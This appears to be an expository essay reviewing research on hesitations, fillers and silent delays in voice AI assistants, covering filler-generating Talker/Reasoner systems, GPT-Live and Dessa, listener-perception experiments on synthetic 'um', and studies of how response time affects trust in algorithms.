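In *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents*, Gonzales, Kalamkar and colleagues (2025) had 24 people interview virtual job candidates who took two, four or eight seconds to reply. Some candidates made thinking gestures and said "Hhm" before every third answer, while others had a progress bar that filled as the reply approached. Participants found the response time most appropriate when the candidate seemed to be thinking, and two-thirds of them preferred that version. The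 preference cannot have come from better information, because only the progress bar showed how much of the wait remained.

A stock phrase is less suitable when delays vary from one question to the next. Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking While Speaking*, built a system that composes fillers to fit the conversation and keeps adding them for as long as the wait lasts. It divides the work between two models. The Talker is a small language model that runs on a laptop and responds quickly. The Reasoner is a large model, such as GPT-5.5 in the 2026 version of the paper, which can search databases and reason at length but often takes several seconds. They produce a reply in these steps:

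1. Software transcribes the user's question and sends it to both models at once.
2. The Reasoner starts work. Since it has not yet produced anything, the system sends the Talker a silence token, a marker meaning that no information is available.
3. The Talker composes a filler from the question and the earlier conversation alone, such as "Let me take a moment to check your inbox", and text-to-speech software voices it.
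4. The Reasoner sends its findings in short pieces. The Talker rewords each piece as conversation, carrying on from what it has already said.
5. If the findings run out while the voice still has sentences to play, the Talker waits for more. If the voice has nothing left to play, the system sends another silence token and the Talker adds another filler.

The voice therefore produces a filler when it has run out of things to say. The Talker composes its first filler before it has any part of the answer. The findings that arrive later are plain statements, with no measure of how likely they are to be wrong.

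In a live trial with 18 people, the Reasoner took an average of 2.9 seconds to produce its first sentence in ordinary conversation, 4.9 when consulting a database and 7.2 when looking through an email inbox. The Talker averaged under a second in all three tasks. It produced an average of 1.34 fillers per reply in the database task and 2.35 in the email task. Participants rated the system more responsive than a large model working alone (4.24 out of 5 compared with 3.46) but less natural (3.83 compared with 4.41). Some were not used to a machine that uses fillers.

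Those fillers gave listeners some information about the task, since looking through an inbox takes longer than chatting. The researchers did not compare the number of fillers with the accuracy of the answers. In separate accuracy tests, they inserted zero to three silence tokens at random before the Reasoner's findings, so by design those fillers gave no information about the task.

### The 2026 ChatGPT voice

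OpenAI's GPT-Live models, which have powered ChatGPT's voice since July 2026, could hesitate for several of these reasons at once. They are full-duplex, so they process incoming speech while producing their own. OpenAI says the model selects many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It says "mhmm" and "yeah" while the user is talking. It also passes some questions to a second model, as the Talker does, and can keep talking until the result comes back. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes the questions it passes on as the harder ones.

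Outside developers can also affect how often a voice hesitates. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), they can set the voice's tone, pace and conversational style through written instructions, and can choose which model does the reasoning. If a hotel asked for a relaxed receptionist and a bank for a brisk adviser, the two might hesitate at different rates over the same question. Neither of OpenAI's announcements explains what makes the voice say "um" or "hmm".

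In TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice*, a writer who disliked the update counted more than 100 filler words and conversational noises in about 20 minutes. Maple, a cheerful voice, said "hmmm" 20 times in about five minutes of conversation. Vale, a British voice, said it less often but drew out words such as "sure" and "right". Arbor, another British voice, made fewer noises but paused in odd places.

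This count was informal. The writer was listening for things that annoyed her, included "yeah, totally" and other sounds that are not hesitations, and held different conversations with each voice. Still, the differences resemble those between Bark's voices and suggest that what a user hears depends partly on the voice they selected. The writer concluded that the sounds are there to make the exchange feel conversational, because ChatGPT could simply retrieve the information and respond. That may be true of many of them, but some of the "hmms" may have covered a real wait for the second model.

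### Dessa

Dessa, a full-duplex speech-to-speech model that the payments company Block announced on 23 October 2026, appears to be a simpler case. The Tribune's *Jack Dorseys Block launches Dessa* quotes the company as saying that it trained the model "from scratch on nothing but human conversation", using no text and no existing model. Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, described talking with it as "full of emotion, nuance, pauses, and a natural cadence". Financial Express' *Why Jack Dorsey’s new voice AI is taking over social feeds* describes a demonstration in which Dessa calls a man by the wrong name, then laughs and stumbles slightly when he corrects it.

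If Block's description is right, nobody typed Dessa's hesitations, and the model would have learned them from people who hesitated for their own reasons. The published accounts also mention no second model that Dessa would have to wait for. Outsiders cannot yet confirm Block's description. CzechCrunch's *Směje se uprostřed věty a mluví jako člověk* says the public can listen to recordings but cannot use the model. It also reports TechCrunch's uncertainty about whether text tags control Dessa's vocal emotion, as they do in some rival systems.

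Listeners have begun to infer reasons for Dessa's pauses. In The Blaze's *Twitter founder's new talking bot nails human speech* (2026), a reviewer describes a demonstration in which Dessa asks a man about the coming winter weather. The reviewer heard "natural hesitancy" in the question, as if the model knew that the man disliked winter. That would be a sensible explanation for a human speaker's hesitation, but Dessa's could be a pattern learned from its training recordings that has nothing to do with this man.

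### What a machine's hesitation could predict

Some machine hesitations, such as the random phrases in the virtual-reality experiment, predict nothing, while others predict something other than the chance of error that the traveller has in mind.

A filler may cover a wait caused by busy servers, or one caused by a question that needed a search or a stronger model. In the second case, the answer may be more reliable than usual. Suppose an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions immediately and gets 56 right. It says "Let me see" before the other 30, passes them to a stronger model and gets 27 right. The error rate is 20% for the immediate answers and 10% for those that follow "Let me see". A traveller who checks the board only after hearing the filler therefore checks the answers that are less likely to be wrong.

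A learned hesitation may instead indicate what was hard for the people in the recordings, such as rare names. It predicts the model's errors only if the model tends to make errors on the same things, which it may not. A model might say "um" before correctly giving the date of an obscure treaty, because people would hesitate there. It might also name a train's usual platform without a pause on a morning when the station has changed the platform.

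Hesitation could be more closely linked to the model's own errors in a system like Dessa, which generates the answer and the hesitation in a single process. A model of this type typically assigns a probability to every sound that could come next. If one answer stands out, its first sound gets most of the probability, but if many answers are about equally plausible, the probability is spread across their first sounds, and "um" might become the most likely next sound. A hesitation that arose this way would resemble the clerk's, because it would occur more often when the speaker had no clear answer. Measurements would be needed to tell whether any current model works like this.

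Hesitation is harder to link to uncertainty when one program chooses the words and another voices them. Kyutai, a French research laboratory, notes that the language model in its own chained system works only with text and so has no access to the hesitation in a user's voice. Information is lost in the other direction too. The text "platform four" is the same whether the language model gave that answer a probability of 95% or 40%, so the program that voices it cannot distinguish a likely answer from a doubtful one. A Talker that receives only the Reasoner's conclusions has the same limitation.

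### How to test for a link with error

An audit could establish whether a particular product's hesitations are informative. Testers would play about 1,000 recorded factual questions with known answers to the assistant. The set should include easy and hard questions, because a system that is nearly always right makes too few errors to study. Srinivas and colleagues, for instance, tested accuracy on 300 general-knowledge questions and on 1,000 from SimpleQA, a harder set chosen because older models got the questions wrong.

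The testers would ask each question 20 times, in separate conversations and at different hours. One group of coders would mark the fillers, silences and drawn-out words before each answer, distinguishing them from listening noises such as "mhmm". To prevent bias, these coders should not know which answers are right. A second group would grade the answers from transcripts with the hesitations removed.

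The main result would be the difference between two error rates:

P(wrong | hesitation) − P(wrong | no hesitation)

For the quiz contestant who was right 50% of the time after an "um" and 90% of the time otherwise, the difference in error rates is 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. For a decorative hesitation, it is zero. The audit has to be large because the difference may be small. Testers would need about 1,100 answers with a hesitation and 1,100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 20% to 25%, by the usual statistical standard. In practice they would need more, because 20 answers to the same question are not independent.

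Asking each question 20 times also lets testers estimate the assistant's internal uncertainty from how much its answers disagree. They can then check whether "um" is more common on questions where the assistant contradicts itself. They can also compare right and wrong answers to the same question. If the wrong ones contain more hesitation, the difficulty of the question can't be the only explanation, since it is the same for both.

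Finding a link would not show what causes it. To find out, testers could change one part of the system at a time and see whether the rate of hesitation changes.

| Possible cause | Change that should affect the hesitation | What the hesitation could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Written into the text | New instructions about style | Whatever the writer's rule depends on |
| Habit learned from recordings | A different voice speaking the same words | Words that people find hard |
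| Filler covering a wait | A faster or slower reasoning model | Questions that take long to process |
| Real delay | A slower network connection | Little about the answer, if only the network is slow |
| The model's own uncertainty | Giving the model the correct answer beforehand | The model's chance of error |

The last change in the table most directly tests the traveller's assumption. Testers could include the day's timetable in the assistant's instructions and ask about the platform again. If the "ums" become rarer while the voice, the delay and the words of the answer stay the same, they probably depended on uncertainty. If they continue at the same rate, the traveller has no reason to treat them as a sign of doubt.

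OpenAI lists results for interruptions, the speed of replies and success at customer-service tasks. Two of its tests measure whether the system correctly handles requests in which the user hesitates, but neither of its announcements lists a test of whether the voice's own hesitations predict its errors. The Indian Express' *Jack Dorsey’s Block unveils new voice AI model* reports that Block released no evaluation of Dessa.

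Even a thorough audit would apply only to the version tested. OpenAI plans to keep replacing the model behind GPT-Live, and Srinivas and colleagues see it as an advantage of their design that the Talker can keep the same manner while the Reasoner changes. A traveller might learn over several months that one assistant is often wrong after a "hmm", but an update to the reasoning model could make that rule useless without changing how the voice sounds.

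## Do listeners hear doubt in a synthetic "um"?

People new to a voice assistant may hear doubt in its "hmm" before they have had time to learn what the sound predicts. To test this, researchers use speech software to produce the same words with and without a hesitation, then ask listeners how the speaker sounds. The researchers decide where each "um" goes, so it cannot come from doubt about the answer. Listeners who judge from short clips how sure the speaker sounds usually hear doubt anyway. Results are mixed when listeners judge competence or honesty, or work with the voice on a task.

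### A robot naming fruit

Lasarcyk, Wollermann and colleagues (2013) had students listen to a machine answering questions and rate how uncertain each answer sounded on a five-point scale. Each answer ended on a falling or rising pitch, and some contained a filler. Answers with both a filler and a rising pitch sounded more uncertain than answers with only one, and neither cue was significantly stronger than the other. This was one of three related tests, with 261 German-speaking students in all. The other two paired a long pause with each of these cues.

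*On the role of disfluent speech for uncertainty in articulatory speech synthesis* (Bellinghausen, Fangmeier and colleagues, 2019) combined all three cues. In the scenario, a research assistant shows a robot pictures of fruit and vegetables and asks what it sees, and the robot replies with a single word, such as "Bananen". The researchers produced the replies with a computer model of the human vocal tract, so they could adjust each cue separately. The robot waited one second or four before answering, sometimes said "äh" first, and ended on a low, slightly raised or strongly raised pitch. Each of four words had nine versions, from a quick reply with falling pitch to one with a long pause, an "äh" and a sharp rise. Thirty-six students rated how uncertain the replies sounded, again on a five-point scale.

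Each cue on its own made the robot sound significantly less certain than the plain version, and all three together made it sound less certain than any one of them. But adding a long pause to an "äh" made no significant difference, and neither did adding a rising pitch to a reply that already had both. Bellinghausen and colleagues made 30 comparisons with only 36 listeners and set a strict significance threshold to avoid false positives, so they could easily have missed small effects. They report which differences were significant but give no effect sizes.

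Uncertainty ratings had no significant correlation with naturalness ratings in either experiment, which gives little support to the explanation that listeners call any awkward-sounding reply uncertain. A more serious limitation is the scenario, in which the robot had a confidence score for each picture that depended on the picture's quality. A student who knew this had good reason to treat "äh" as a report of the score. Nobody has told the traveller that his assistant's "um" depends on anything, so he has no such reason.

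In *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults*, Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues (2024) used the same three cues with 28 autistic and 28 non-autistic adults. Both groups reliably distinguished the levels of uncertainty. The researchers had expected the groups to differ, because earlier research had found that autistic listeners often have more trouble inferring emotions and intentions from tone of voice. The autistic listeners did give somewhat lower uncertainty ratings, but the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the ratings for all three cues. With 28 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

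### Fillers, pitch and speed

Later voices sound more conversational because researchers train them on unscripted speech. In *Synthesising Uncertainty*, Székely, Mendelson and Gustafson (2017) built one that could add fillers, draw out words and vary its vocal effort (how forcefully it spoke). When it spoke sentences expressing the speaker's beliefs, listeners thought the speaker sounded less certain if the voice used less vocal effort, added fillers, or drew out function words such as "the" and "of".

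Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues, in *Where's the uh, hesitation?* (2022), trained a voice on 25 unscripted monologues by a male speaker of Irish English and used it to produce eight sentences beginning with "I think". They made each sentence with no filler, with an "uh" at the start, and with an "uh" in the middle, as in "I think that's the more uh, accurate version". They also varied the pitch and speed, using three levels of each, which gave 27 versions of each sentence and 216 clips in total. They recruited 35 listeners online and excluded one from the analysis. Listeners rated each clip by moving a slider between "very hesitant" and "very confident", recorded as a number from 0 to 100.

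Clips with no filler sounded most confident, and clips with an "uh" in the middle sounded least confident. Higher pitch and slower speech also lowered the ratings, but the filler had the strongest effect. Kirkland and colleagues report an F statistic for each cue, which compares the variation associated with the cue to the variation expected by chance. It was 598 for the filler, 99 for pitch and 52 for speed. These figures do not show how many points each cue moved the ratings on the slider, but they can be roughly compared with each other because the same people judged three levels of each cue.

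This ranking depends partly on how far the researchers varied each cue. Average pitch rose by more than a third, from 107 hertz at the low setting to 147 at the high one, while speed rose by less than a fifth, from 3.24 to 3.84 syllables a second. A voice that slowed to half its normal speed might sound more doubtful than one that said "uh".

Another problem is that a listener who heard "uh" could move the slider towards "very hesitant" simply because the speaker had hesitated, without concluding that the speaker doubted the statement. The robot experiments avoid this because the students rated uncertainty. Paying close attention to hesitation may also exaggerate its effect. Carlson's *Prosodic Cues for Hesitation* notes that people often miss hesitations in normal conversation, even when they listen carefully. Someone rating 216 clips for hesitancy will probably notice far more hesitations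 than the traveller does.

Researchers also disagree about how the cues combine. Suppose an "uh" lowers a confidence rating by 20 points and slow speech lowers it by 10. If the cues are additive, together they lower it by 30. If together they lower it by only 25, the cues interact, but the combination still sounds less confident than either cue alone. Lasarcyk and colleagues called their cues additive because two sounded more uncertain than one, which is true in both cases. Székely and colleagues found interactions, particularly between fillers and drawn-out words. Kirkland and colleagues found that the effects mostly added up, but that the difference between low and medium pitch was significant only in clips without a filler, possibly because an obvious "uh" makes a small difference in pitch harder to notice. A designer who wants a voice to sound moderately sure therefore can't just add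 up the effects of the separate cues.

### Unsure or incompetent?

Sounding unsure of one answer is different from sounding incompetent. A doctor who says "um" before naming a rare disease may seem careful, and a patient may trust her more for it.

*Pardon my disfluency* (Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely, 2023) tested how competent a synthetic speaker sounds, using 14 talks of 30 to 40 seconds each. Half were science lectures, and half gave instructions for outdoor skills such as building a shelter. Every version had either four or eight word repetitions. The extra four were in places where people either often or seldom repeat themselves. Half of the versions also had an "um" between the repeated words, as in "we'll um we'll discuss". Twenty listeners rated the speaker from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

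The "ums" made the speaker sound less confident and made listeners less willing to rely on him to teach them something new, but they did not significantly lower his ratings for general competence. The repetitions lowered all three ratings, and eight repetitions did more harm when they included less common types.

A second experiment shows the size of the effect better because it included a fluent version. Its disfluent lectures had repetitions but no "ums". Half of the 32 listeners heard a version in which the same synthetic voice briefly apologized for being anxious. The table shows the average ratings of general competence on a scale from 1 to 7.

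| Version of the lecture | Without the apology | With the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 5.69 | 5.13 |
| Four repetitions | 4.69 | 5.19 |
| Eight repetitions, including common ones | 4.13 | 4.63 |
| Eight repetitions, including unusual ones | 3.38 | 4.81 |

Without the apology, the gap between the highest and lowest averages was 2.3 points, nearly twice the standard deviation of the ratings. With the apology, none of the differences in general competence was significant. Although the software was not nervous, listeners seem to have attributed the repetitions to nerves, much as Arnold's listeners attributed a speaker's hesitations to object agnosia.

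Kirkland and colleagues remark that listeners attributed anxiety to speakers they knew were not real, but do not report asking listeners whether they thought the speakers were real. One participant commented that admitting to anxiety was a "classic public speaking mistake", which sounds like advice to a real person.

*Evaluating the Impact of Disfluencies on the Perception of Speaker Competence* (Kirkland, Włodarczak and colleagues, 2023) included an "um" in every clip and varied the words around it. Forty listeners heard four versions of each of 15 definitions of scientific terms and rated the speaker's competence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.80 when the speaker abandoned a phrase and replaced it ("is known um is called"), 3.11 when he repeated a single function word ("the um the"), and 3.17 when he repeated a verb phrase ("is called um is called"). Since every clip contained "um",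 its presence can't explain the difference. The experiment had no fluent version for comparison, so it can't show how much the "um" lowered the ratings.

These results suggest that an assistant could say "Um, platform four" and sound less sure without sounding much less competent. Saying "Platform five, um, platform four" would probably make it sound less competent than the "um" alone.

### Honesty

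In the treasure game described earlier, listeners who knew that the speaker might deceive them suspected a lie when she was disfluent. *Enhancing Synthetic Speech with Filled Pauses* (Kock, 2007) found the opposite for refusals. Dutch-speaking participants heard short exchanges in which someone turned down an invitation to lunch, an offer of coffee or a request for a lift home. They heard each refusal with and without a filler and chose the version that sounded more like a lie or an excuse. They tended to choose the one without the filler. The pattern was similar for a human voice and a plainly artificial synthetic voice.

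The situation may explain why these listeners were less suspicious. Someone who says "um" before declining lunch is more likely to be worried about disappointing the person who asked than to be lying. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because participants compared the friendliness of the two replies before they judged honesty. With the synthetic voice, they generally found the reply with the filler friendlier in two of the three exchanges. After calling a reply friendly, they may have been less willing to call it a lie.

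Kock did not test the honesty results for statistical significance, and one of the exchanges in the human voice had only 20 judges. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that "um" makes a machine sound honest, but it is a reason to doubt that customers will always hear a hesitant refusal as evasive.

The lecture experiment does not settle the question. Kirkland and colleagues found that "ums" had no overall effect on how sincere the speaker sounded, and that repetitions had an effect only when "ums" accompanied them. They describe the direction of this effect inconsistently. They report in their results that the lectures with eight repetitions in common places sounded more sincere than the other versions, but conclude in their discussion that more repetitions made the speaker sound less sincere.

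### Human and artificial voices compared

Kock's participants responded similarly to human and synthetic fillers. Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025), in *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, made a larger comparison using tone of voice instead of fillers. People recorded statements about geography and trivia in both a confident and a doubtful tone, and a commercial voice-cloning service produced AI versions of the same voices. Forty Mandarin speakers then rated 320 recordings on 16 seven-point scales. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

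On average, listeners rated the human voices 0.45 standard deviations more confident than the AI voices and 0.60 standard deviations more trustworthy. But the relationship between confidence and trustworthiness was similar for both. When a listener rated a recording one standard deviation higher for confidence, its trustworthiness rating was about 0.97 points higher if the voice was human and 1.05 points higher if it was AI.

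Chen and colleagues interpret this as an effect of confident prosody, but they calculated it from the listeners' ratings of confidence, not from the tone the speakers used. A listener who likes a voice may give it high ratings for both confidence and trustworthiness, so the calculation can't show that the tone caused the trust. Still, listeners who heard less confidence in an AI voice tended to trust it less, as they did with a human voice.

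When Chen and colleagues combined the scales into broader measures, human voices that sounded faster, louder and more confident were more appealing overall, but AI voices that sounded this way were not. The researchers conclude that listeners treat AI voices as outsiders, whose expressive speech earns them less social approval. This difference in appeal may matter for a companion that people are supposed to like. The link between confidence and trust is more relevant to the traveller, and it was almost the same for human and AI voices.

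Artificial fillers differ more clearly from human ones in how they affect listening. In natural speech, people recognize a word faster after an "uh" than after a silence of the same length. In *The Effect of Filled Pauses and Speaking Rate on Speech Comprehension*, Dall, Wester and Corley (2014) tested whether this is also true of synthetic speech. Participants saw a word on a screen, then listened to a sentence and pressed a button as soon as they heard the word. The researchers compared response times when the word followed a silent pause with those when it followed a hesitation (an "uh", an "oh" or a repetition).

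With natural recordings, 30 listeners responded 39 milliseconds faster after a hesitation than after a silence. Responses were 42 milliseconds faster with vocoded speech, which software rebuilds from measurements of a recording. With fully synthetic speech, listeners were 15 milliseconds slower after a hesitation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dall and colleagues wondered whether the synthetic sentences had been too slow, so they matched the length of those sentences to the natural ones and tested 32 new people. These listeners were 22 milliseconds faster after a natural hesitation and 23 milliseconds slower after a synthetic one, and both differences were statistically significant.

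The likely reason is that the synthetic fillers were poor. The software had learned from people reading prepared sentences, which contain no fillers, so it built "uh" from the weak vowel that begins words such as "about", and some of the results were very long and others very short. Two years later, *Synthesising Filled Pauses* (Dall, Tomalin and Wester, 2016) still described text-to-speech fillers as unconvincing. The result for vocoded speech supports this explanation, because that speech was also processed by software but kept the speaker's own "uh". *Interactive Hesitation Synthesis and Its Evaluation* (2017) reports that earlier tests of dialogue systems had found that hesitations lowered ratings of speech quality.

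Dall and colleagues measured how fast people recognized a word, not whether they heard doubt, so their results don't contradict the robot experiments. Listeners may hear doubt in any synthetic "uh" they can recognize, but it may help them only if its sound and timing are realistic. If so, a crude filler could make an assistant sound unsure and also make it harder to follow. Neither group tested both effects with the same voice.

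### Working with a hesitant partner

In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had people play a game with a synthetic voice. The player and the voice took turns naming an object on a grid for the other to pick out. Each could see some objects that the other could not. The voice either named its objects fluently or began with "uh" or "um". The analysis covered 30 people who played with the fluent voice and 26 who played with the hesitant one. The players knew that their partner was a speech agent, and a screen that read "Finding partner..." encouraged them to think of it as independent. The voice was actually a set of recordings that the researchers had prepared.

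Before and after the game, players answered nine questions about their partner's competence and dependability. Ratings of the fluent voice fell significantly, while ratings of the hesitant voice barely changed. This surprised the researchers, who had expected hesitation to make the agent seem less competent. They report an effect size of 0.062 for the difference between the two changes, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible), but applying the usual formula to their reported test result gives about 0.20.

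Jacka and colleagues conclude that players found the hesitant voice more competent, but their tests show only that ratings of the two voices changed differently over the game. They report no direct comparison of the voices afterward. Players gave the first ratings before hearing either voice, so those ratings reflect what people expected of speech agents in general. The hesitant voice met those expectations but did not exceed them, and the fluent voice fell short.

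The researchers also checked whether the voice's hesitation changed how players spoke. A player who could see two rings, for example, might say "the small ring" even when their partner could see only one. The estimated effect was too uncertain to show whether hesitation influenced such descriptions.

### Why the results differ

The table sorts the main experiments by what listeners knew, what they did and what they judged.

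| Experiment | Did listeners know it was a machine? | Task | Judgement | Effect of hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasarcyk and colleagues; Bellinghausen and colleagues, robot | Yes | Rating clips | Certainty | Less certain |
| Kirkland and colleagues, "I think" sentences | Not stated | Rating clips | Confidence | Less confident |
| Kirkland and colleagues, lectures | Researchers assumed so | Rating clips | Confidence and competence | "Um" lowered confidence; repetitions lowered both |
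| Kock | Yes | Comparing clips | Honesty | More honest |
| Jacka and colleagues | Yes | Playing a game | Competence and dependability | Ratings held steady, while those of the fluent voice fell |

Knowing that the voice is synthetic does not explain the disagreement. Students who knew a robot was speaking heard doubt in its speech, and players who knew their partner was artificial did not think less of it for hesitating. Knowledge might still have a smaller effect, which researchers could test by playing the same realistic recording to two groups and telling only one that it was synthetic.

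The difference between certainty and competence explains more. A player might think the voice was unsure whether it was looking at a hammer, yet still consider it a dependable partner. Jacka and colleagues did not ask how certain the voice sounded, so players may have heard doubt. The lecture experiment also fits this explanation, since "ums" made the speaker seem less confident but not significantly less competent in general.

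The type of hesitation matters as well. Jacka's voice hesitated only at the start of a phrase. In the "I think" sentences, an "uh" at the start lowered apparent confidence less than one in the middle. Unlike the speakers in the experiments that found lower competence, Jacka's voice did not repeat words or correct itself.

Playing a game also gives people more evidence than hearing a single sentence in a clip, where they can judge the speaker only by its words and sound. A player who hears the voice name one object after another, and finds each on the grid, has a better reason to think it knows what it is doing. By the tenth object, the "um" may seem like a habit. This is a plausible explanation for the steady ratings, but Jacka and colleagues asked for ratings only before and after the game, so they cannot show whether players' opinions changed during it.

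None of this explains why the fluent voice lost ground. It did the same job as the hesitant one, and players received no feedback on whether their choices were right. Jacka and colleagues suggest that the hesitant voice seemed better suited to a game in which each partner had incomplete information. Alternatively, hesitation may have made the voice seem more human, but ratings of human-likeness did not differ significantly. The result is probably not an accident of sampling, but it comes from one short game with one set of recordings.

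A clearer test would use the same recordings for both tasks. Some people would play the game, others would only hear clips from it, and everyone would rate the voice's certainty and competence. If only the people who heard clips found the hesitant voice less certain, playing the game must have changed how players interpreted its "ums". If the players also heard doubt but still rated the voice as competent, the earlier results would differ mainly because participants were asked about different things.

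## Does a machine that takes longer seem to have thought harder?

A voice assistant can also hesitate silently. Suppose the traveller asks which platform the York train leaves from, hears nothing for four seconds, and then hears "Platform four." He will check the board if he takes the silence as doubt, but he may go straight to the platform if he thinks the assistant was looking carefully at the timetable. People draw both conclusions about each other's delays, and experiments have found evidence that they draw both about machines' delays too.

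### Doubt or effort

Van de Calseyde, Keren and Zeelenberg (2014) argue in *Decision time as information in judgment and choice* that people judge how much someone doubted a decision by how long that person took to make it. Their evidence comes from several experiments and data from the television talent show *The Voice*.

Van de Calseyde's doctoral thesis, *Implicit cues in social interaction and decision making* (2014), describes experiments on the same idea. He asked 148 students to imagine two job offers, one paying €40,000 a year and the other €41,000. When both companies took five days to decide, 10% of the students chose the lower salary. When the company with the lower salary made its offer immediately and the other still took five days, 67% did. In a similar experiment, 51 students chose between two rooms at the same rent. Only 4% took the smaller room when both households took a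 day to decide, but 58% took it when its residents offered it immediately. The choices were imaginary, but the students were willing to give up money or space to join people who seemed sure they wanted them.

Hesitation can make someone look better or worse, depending on what they then do. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) had people read about men who found a wallet full of cash. Hesitating made a man who returned the wallet seem less honest, and a man who kept it seem less dishonest, than if he had acted at once. Evans and van de Calseyde similarly found in *The effects of observed decision time on expectations of extremity and cooperation* that people expect quick decisions about sharing money to be either very selfish or very generous.

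It is reasonable to associate delay with doubt, but delay can also come from caution. In many models of decision making, people gather evidence for each option until one of them reaches a threshold. Weak evidence takes longer to reach the threshold and more often leads to a wrong choice. People can also be slow because they have set a high threshold, which makes their choices more accurate. An onlooker who sees only the delay cannot tell whether the evidence was weak or the threshold was high.

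Observers tend to consider effort when a task seems to need it. Kruger and colleagues (2004) told people that an artist had spent 18 hours on one painting and 4 hours on another. People preferred whichever painting they thought had taken longer. But Kupor and colleagues (2014) found that more thought made a decision seem better only when the decision was difficult.

### Slow forecasts

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, tested whether people give machines the same credit for effort as they give humans. In two of their seven studies, which involved 1,928 people in total, participants imagined forecasting students' success or a company's sales with help from either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. They read that some predictions had come "immediately" and others "after a long pause", or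 similar phrases. Participants judged the colleague's slow predictions more accurate than quick ones, but the algorithm's slow predictions less accurate.

A third study asked 486 people to rate forecasts for accuracy and effort from 1 to 7. A colleague's slow forecasts averaged 4.85 for accuracy and quick ones 3.34. An algorithm's slow forecasts averaged 4.69 and quick ones 4.91, so delay lowered the algorithm's accuracy ratings much less than it raised the colleague's. The accuracy question reminded participants how long the forecast had taken, which may have exaggerated both differences.

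Participants thought that a slow forecast had taken more effort, whether a person or an algorithm made it. But 81% said forecasting sales was difficult for a human, and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. The more effort they thought a colleague had made, the more accurate they judged the forecast, but for the algorithm, perceived effort and perceived accuracy were unrelated. This explains why delay did not help the algorithm, but not why it did harm. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people might take slowness as a sign of a bug, but they did not test this.

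Two experiments with 100 people each tested the role of difficulty. Participants read that a prediction was easy because nine or ten useful pieces of information were available, or very difficult because only one or two were. When the prediction was difficult, participants judged slow answers more accurate than quick ones. When it was easy, they judged slow answers less accurate in one experiment and showed no significant preference in the other.

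Efendić and colleagues conclude that delay has a similar effect for humans and algorithms once people know how difficult the task is. Their data support this only in part. Difficulty did change how people interpreted a delay, with no sign that the change differed for algorithms. But in both experiments a slow reply still improved judgements of the colleague more than judgements of the algorithm, and delay had no significant overall effect on the latter. Also, the difficult predictions were difficult because information was missing, not because they needed a lot of computation, which would be an obvious reason for a machine to take longer.

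The strongest evidence that delay affects what people do comes from a study in which 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 upcoming English football matches. Each prediction was shown with a response time, either quick (about 1 to 3 seconds) or slow (about 11 to 13). Participants chose three predictions and earned five pence for each one that came true. The researchers had assigned the times at random, so quick predictions were no more likely to be right, but they made up 63.5% of the choices. The figure was 67.6% among Americans, who knew less about the league, and 59.3% among British participants. People may rely more on timing when they know little about the subject, and the traveller knows nothing about today's platforms.

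Getting used to a slow algorithm did not seem to improve people's opinion of it. In another football study, 236 people saw either only quick predictions or only slow ones, and rated each prediction for accuracy and persuasiveness. The average rating for quick predictions barely changed, from 4.77 out of 7 on the first match to 4.74 on the twelfth, while the average for slow ones fell from 4.33 to 3.96.

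### A chatbot that kept people waiting

The people in those studies only read about delays. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 American adults had to wait while using a text chatbot for three tasks. Half did creative work, such as inventing a slogan. The others worked on advice, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist.

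The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, then the standard model in the free version of ChatGPT. Each participant watched a pulsing cursor for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every reply began. The software requested the reply immediately and held back the text until the time was up, so the extra wait did not improve the answer.

Participants rated the replies once, after all three tasks. On a seven-point scale, the average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness higher after 9-second waits than after 2-second waits (6.44 compared with 6.19), but the rating after 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. Delay had no significant effect on whether people trusted the information.

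The increase in perceived thoughtfulness was about a third of a standard deviation, and even the 2-second group thought the replies were thoughtful. With about 80 people at each delay, a simple comparison of two groups has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting an effect this small. Delay could therefore have changed trust just as much without the experiment detecting it.

Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing, and about 45% said it had little or no effect on them. Others suspected a technical problem, particularly after 20-second waits, and one wondered whether their internet connection had failed. Delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text. The waits may have made the replies seem more thoughtful without making people more likely to use them.

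### Quick robots look sure

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) measured perceived confidence instead of thoughtfulness or accuracy. In the first of seven experiments, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices and response times with the same statistical rules, so the person and the robot performed identically on average.

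Both the person and the robot seemed more confident when they chose quickly. The slope relating response time to apparent confidence was −8.83 for the person and −11.13 for the robot, so the same delay lowered the robot's apparent confidence by about a quarter more. But the robot also seemed more confident overall, averaging 54.2 compared with 45.7 for the person.

This gap persisted when the researchers removed the pictures of the two agents and called the robot a computer algorithm. It was smaller in a quiz about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, where the algorithm averaged 63.2 and the person 59.1.

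Prior beliefs about accuracy seem to cause at least part of the gap. In another experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one far more accurate than the other. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, but participants still rated the one that had done better as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1).

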